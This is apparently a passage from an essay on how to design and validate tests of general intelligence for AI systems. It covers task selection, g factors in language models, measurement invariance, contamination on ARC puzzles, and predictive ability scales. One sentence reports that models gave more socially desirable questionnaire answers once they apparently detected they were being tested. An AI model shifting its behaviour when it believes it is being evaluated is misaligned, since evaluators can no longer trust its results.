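Test designers who drew tasks from a list of jobs would still depend on statisticians to define each occupation and on employers to define good performance in it. They would also have to decide whether a job with a million workers should count more than one with a thousand. A list of jobs also leaves out unpaid activities such as raising a child, making friends or playing music at home.

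Hawkins also favours testing competence in real work. He argues that artificial tasks based on intuitions about intelligence have a poor record, and he borrows companies' methods for checking that a statistical model is reliable. One is to test a system on work done after its training data ends. Developers could train a model only on material from before the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin, give it the earlier research that the paper drew on, and see whether it can solve the same problem. He would also vary how much help the system gets. In an office task, testers might tell it which rules are likely to conflict or leave it to work this out from the job manual.

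Developers may have spent months training a system for a particular job, so examiners who want to measure learning would have to add a learning phase. For instance, they could invent a company with its own products, forms and rules for the system to learn, then change a procedure to test transfer.

### How designers can document their choices

All of these methods rely on someone's judgement, so designers should make that judgement visible. They can start by publishing a written map of the range before they choose any tasks. The map below shows how many tasks of each kind an invented battery has.

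| Domain | Text | Images and sound | Physical objects | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Language | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Art | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sport | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Social tasks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The battery covers all five domains, but 21 of its 40 tasks use only text and two involve physical objects. Readers can see that it has a problem like the pigeon battery's, and that none of its tasks involves handling laboratory equipment or making a sculpture. The designers should explain why they left out each kind of task that is missing. They should also publish the tasks they rejected, with their reasons. Raji and colleagues could criticise GLUE's task selection in detail because its designers had explained how they chose the tasks.

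Several panels should work independently, with members from different countries and occupations, because a panel of AI researchers may know a lot about mathematics and very little about dance. Suppose two panels each decide which of 100 candidate tasks belong in the battery. Both accept 50 and both reject 20, while each accepts 15 that the other rejects. They agree on 70% of the tasks, but since each panel accepts 65, they would agree on 54.5% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.70 − 0.545) ÷ (1 − 0.545), or 0.34. This is fairly low and suggests that the panels have different ideas of what they are trying to measure.

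Agreement between panels doesn't prove that they are right, because they may share the same blind spots. Examiners could test whether the panels' disagreements affect the results by having each panel build its own battery and giving all the batteries to the same systems. The scores here are invented.

| System | Panel 1's battery | Panel 2's battery | Panel 3's battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 72 | 70 | 41 |
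| J | 65 | 61 | 66 |
| K | 48 | 50 | 47 |

H beats J on two of the batteries but does much worse than J on the third. If the first two panels consisted of academics and the third of craftspeople and sports coaches, the claim that H is more generally intelligent than J would depend on which experts the organisers had invited. J does better than K whichever panel chose the tasks.

The designers should also state who paid for the test battery, who can certify a result and who may change the tasks later. Aguilera Briones recommends the same kind of audit for definitions of AGI. He compares a definition written by a company that profits from a particular verdict to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Such a standard may be technically sound, but outsiders have good reason to check it.

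Finally, designers can hold out a whole domain. Hawkins describes a similar method, in which testers keep certain groups of data out of a model's training to see whether it can cope with them. The organisers of a battery could ask experts to prepare tasks in six domains, then pick one domain at random and keep it secret until developers have submitted their systems. If a system averages 80 in the five announced domains and 78 in the secret one, its score probably helps predict how it would do on tasks outside the battery. If it gets 45 in the secret domain, the 80 may reflect preparation for the announced ones, or the secret domain may be harder, which the human scores would help to show. This is the most direct check on whether results from a sample of tasks apply to other tasks, though it can't cover a domain that none of the experts thought of.

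## Do the scores mean the same for machines as for people?

Even a well-chosen battery of tests covers only a small part of what its users want to know about. Psychologists have good evidence that a person's score on a short test can support much broader conclusions, but the same score from a machine may not support them.

### Why a short test says so much about a person

In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a popular intelligence test, each question shows a pattern of shapes with one piece missing, and the test-taker picks the missing piece from six or eight options. The standard version has 60 questions. John Raven designed the test in the 1930s for a study of families at home, school and work, where the usual tests would have taken hours (Yang and Kunda, 2023, *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*).

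Few people need to complete patterns in their jobs, but scores on a pattern-completion test are informative because people who do well on it also tend to do well on other intelligence tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on a wide range of mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

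Charles Spearman, with whom Raven had studied, explained such correlations by a general factor, *g*, that affects performance on every test. In the simplest version, a test's loading is the correlation between its scores and *g*, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. If every loading is 0.7, any two tests correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and *g* accounts for 49% of the differences in scores on each test. For people, the actual share is typically 40% to 50%.

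Scores on tests of mental abilities also predict school achievement and job performance, as Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) note in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. This evidence comes from people, so it can't show what a machine's score predicts.

### What *g* describes

The general factor describes how members of a population differ, not how any one mind works. Suppose engine power accounts for 80% of the differences in top speed among 1,000 cars. No single car gets 80% of its speed from its engine and the rest from its wheels, because it couldn't move without both. If all 1,000 cars were identical, there would be no differences for engine power to explain, but every car would still need its engine. Yang and Kunda similarly distinguish the factors that explain differences from the components that make a system work.

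A general factor in test scores doesn't prove that a single ability underlies them. Scores can also correlate because complex tests each require several abilities, so any two tests are likely to share some. Researchers therefore can't assume that machines have a general factor because people do, and have to look for one in the scores of many machines.

### A general factor among language models

Several studies have done this with language models.

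| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | Three factors, which together explain 82% of the differences |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor that explains 66%, plus a weaker factor for knowledge and reading |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 10 | One factor that explains 75% |

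Burnell, who later led DeepMind's work on the ten faculties, interpreted the three factors in the 2023 study as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). The statistical model fitted the data poorly, partly because the study included only 29 language models, but a second method better suited to small samples gave a similar grouping. The study may have found three factors partly because it tested next-word prediction directly. Models trained to follow instructions tended to do better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, a trade-off that one general factor can't describe.

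Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, which is much higher than in people. However, nine of their 12 tests came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. None of the 12 tested vision, short-term memory or speed. The tests were also unusually reliable, partly because many were very long. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63.

The correlations may also depend on which abilities researchers compare. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found one factor in the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, but a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge. The paper accepted correlations based on as few as five models, so this figure may be far from the true value.

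These studies suggest that if a typical language model does well on one text benchmark, it will probably do well on similar ones. They don't show whether the model will learn quickly, because none of them included a learning phase.

### Are the models separate cases?

A study of 591 language models may have far fewer independent cases than a study of 591 people, because developers often take an existing model, train it a little further and release it under a new name. If 500 models are variants of ten originals, a strength or weakness in one original can appear 50 times in the data.

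Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed those with nearly identical results or similar names. They found much the same in two larger samples with less filtering. This makes it less likely that near-copies produced the general factor, but models with different names can still share training data and methods.

A second problem is that model size could make scores on different tests correlate, since larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age. If two tests each correlate at 0.8 with model size and have nothing else in common, they will still correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

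In Ilić and Gignac's data, models' scores on the general factor correlated at 0.54 with their number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The number of parameters therefore accounts for less than a third of the variation in those scores. But it is only a rough measure of scale, because it doesn't include the amount of data or computation used in training.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested the effect of model size more directly. He used 19 sets of tasks from one benchmark and subtracted the score predicted from each model's size. The average correlation between the sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained only part of the correlation.

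Kearns also argued that the dominant factor in such data is largely a stand-in for model size. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. When he included size and allowed for scores levelling off near the top and bottom of the scale, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But allowing for the levelling off without including size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%. The dominant factor seems to have disappeared mainly because he changed the scale of the scores. This is another reason not to treat a general factor in models as a fixed property of machine intelligence.

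### The same question can measure different things

Even if people and models both have a general factor, a test may not measure the same thing in each group. In one old puzzle, a farmer has to take a fox, a goose and a bag of grain across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of the three, and he can't leave the fox alone with the goose or the goose alone with the grain. A person who has never heard the puzzle has to reason it out, but a language model may have read the solution thousands of times and could be recalling it.

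Suppose examiners include this puzzle in a reasoning test. The table shows invented results for people and models that do equally well on the other questions.

| Other questions solved | People who solve the puzzle | Models that solve the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 94% |
| 50% | 45% | 95% |
| 75% | 75% | 96% |

The river-crossing puzzle separates good reasoners from poor ones among people, but it barely distinguishes one model from another. The examiners could confirm that the models rely on recall by giving the farmer a boat that holds everything, so that one crossing is enough. A model that still describes seven crossings has recalled the old answer.

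A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same ability, on the same scale, in different groups. A common way to check this is to describe each question by

score = starting level + loading × ability + error

and compare the starting level and loading in the two groups. The puzzle fails on both, because models start too high and their scores barely rise with ability. *Position* (2025), which argues for tests made specifically for AI, explains that there are weaker forms of invariance too. If only the loadings match, for example, the question responds to ability in the same way in both groups, but the scores of people and machines still aren't directly comparable.

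Examiners can drop one bad question, but dropping questions won't repair a test if models recall the answers to most of it. The check also requires many test-takers from each group. If researchers ran one model 500 times, its answers would differ mostly by chance, whereas 500 people differ in ability. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether to treat a model as one individual or a population.

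### Do human tests work on language models?

The clearest evidence against using human tests on models comes from personality questionnaires. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that psychologists carefully check whether a test still measures the same thing (invariance) even when they move it from one group of people to another. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises the results of giving three models a standard questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers didn't form the five personality traits found in people, although a common reliability check looked fine.

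The same paper describes studies in which models refused about 30% of questions from human questionnaires, and in which scores shifted by 5% to 20% when researchers translated a question. Models also gave more socially desirable answers as they worked through a questionnaire, apparently because they detected that they were being tested.

These results show that a questionnaire can fail badly when given to models, but they are weaker evidence about ability tests, because a tendency to agree with statements doesn't help a model solve an arithmetic problem. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, which examined tests of sexism, racism and morality, recommends measuring behaviour in tasks close to real use instead of relying on questionnaires.

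Some evidence supports using human ability tests on machines. Ilić and Gignac found that reading and specialised knowledge formed one factor in models, and the two are also very closely related in people. Mathematics is among the best indicators of general ability in both groups. But this resemblance doesn't show that individual questions work the same way for both.

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind defend their use of human faculties on practical grounds, saying they want to measure what a system can accomplish, whatever method it uses. They accept that some human abilities may not matter for machines and that machines may have abilities people lack. Measuring accomplishment is enough to compare results on the tasks in the test. If a machine and a person both solve 80% of the problems, they did equally well on those problems, but we need separate evidence to conclude that the machine will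 do as well as the person on other tasks.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) illustrates the problem with a dog that takes a written intelligence test. The dog scores zero because it can't read, though it has some intelligence. A language model has an advantage on such a test because it has read far more than any person, so its score could overstate how well it would do at unfamiliar tasks.

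### Copies and lookalikes

Even without contamination, training can raise a score, because the system may have practised on thousands of new tasks of the same kind as those in the test.

Developers can search their training data for copies of test tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test tasks from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning in different words. Such a search can find a reworded copy, but it isn't designed to find a test task that shares only the same kind of rule with a training task.

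Training a system on puzzles that resemble those in a test can help it almost as much as training it on the test puzzles themselves. Suppose a test combines 20 basic rules, two at a time. There are only 190 pairs, so a developer who generates 5,000 random puzzles will cover each pair about 26 times on average. The system will then have practised every combination of rules in the examiners' secret puzzles, even if the pictures are new.

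*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could do this on a much larger scale. A model generates new puzzles and solves them, software checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of examples. The ARC team believes something like this happened with its first two tests, deliberately or by accident.

Its evidence includes a passage from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles store colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The team's prompt contained only the numbers, with no reference to ARC or the colours, but the model's reasoning on one puzzle included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)".

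This is strong evidence that Gemini's training included ARC material. It is much weaker evidence that Google trained it on large numbers of similar puzzles, since the model could have learned the colours from public puzzles and discussions of them. It also doesn't show how much training on ARC material raised Gemini's score.

A system trained on lookalikes may gain real skill at that kind of puzzle, just as a student who works through hundreds of algebra problems gets better at algebra. So practising on lookalikes isn't necessarily cheating. But, as with Chollet's chess programs, that skill isn't evidence of an ability to learn unfamiliar things.

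### How far private tasks and a learning phase help

Keeping tasks private prevents developers from training on copies of them, as long as the tasks don't leak. But it does little to prevent training on similar tasks if the private tasks follow the same patterns as the public ones. This is why the ARC team says private tasks must differ substantially from public examples, as most of the private ARC-AGI-3 games do.

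A learning phase adds some protection, because the pre-test shows what a system can already do. But earlier training can also make a system learn faster. Suppose systems L and M both win 10 games in 100 at a newly invented board game, and L's developers had already trained it on 50,000 other invented board games. After 50 practice games, L wins 70 in 100 and M wins 40. If L and M then learn an invented language at the same speed, L's learning advantage is probably specific to board games.

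The meaning of a score also depends on how closely the practice tasks resemble the exam. *GDPevo* (2026), which tests whether AI agents improve with experience at business tasks, has 24 groups of tasks, each with five for practice and five for the exam. The designers spread the rules of each business across the practice tasks and combined them in new ways in the exam. They warn that a system can improve by reusing a template if practice shows the exact procedure needed in the exam. If practice is unrelated to the exam, a lack of improvement doesn't show that the system can't learn.

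### How often designers check what a score means

Test designers often give little evidence that a score measures what they say it does. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| What the benchmark's designers did | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
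| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Used statistical tests or reported uncertainty | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions were for concepts that researchers define in different ways or have not clearly defined. The percentages are approximate, because two experts reviewing the same article agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without presenting them at these conferences.

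One of its examples shows how a good test for people can mislead when used on machines. AIME is an American mathematics contest that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. That is sensible for students, but a model could do well on AIME and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues recommend separately measuring skills that a test requires but isn't meant to assess. If a reasoning test requires knowledge of geography, examiners should first check whether the model has it. The researchers also recommend searching for contamination, keeping some tasks private, and studying whether a model's errors come from lacking the tested ability or from something else, such as the answer format.

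### Predicting success on new tasks

The most useful check on a score is whether it predicts what a system will do next. An average is a poor guide to this. A model that solves 80% of the problems in a mathematics test will probably solve about 80% of similar ones, but nobody can tell from the average which problems it will fail.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated tasks and systems on the same scales. They defined 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, attention, several areas of knowledge, and how unusual the task is. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on each scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for a very high one. The researchers then tested 15 models and defined each model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

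Suppose a model has an ability of 4 in logical reasoning and 2 in social understanding. It will probably fail a question that requires level 1 reasoning and level 4 social understanding, because its social understanding is below the level required. Unlike a general factor, this ability profile comes only from the model's own results, so it doesn't change when researchers add other models to the study.

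Zhou and colleagues trained software to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer each question correctly. They scored the predictions by how often the software gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Questions to predict | Average score |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
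| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 |

The predictions remained useful outside the tested tasks but became less accurate. The drop on entirely new benchmarks was largest for models that reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because their battery had too few questions that were hard for the best models. Current models are much stronger, so the battery would need harder questions to predict their failures.

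*Nature* published the study in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). *ADeLe*, Microsoft's article about the method, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 version of the paper, GPT-4o scores 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. These 2025 scores measure how well the software ranks questions, not the percentage of predictions that are correct, so they are not equivalent to the 88% accuracy figure.

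Few questions in this battery required models to interact with their surroundings or adapt to changes, so researchers would need a separate study to find out whether scores from learning phases predict later learning. They could measure how quickly 40 independently developed systems learn an invented language, a board game and how to use a piece of laboratory equipment, then measure how quickly each system learns the procedures of a real workplace. If the systems that learn these tasks fastest also learn the workplace procedures fastest, even when compared with systems of similar size and training, the scores would have some of the support that psychologists already have for human tests.
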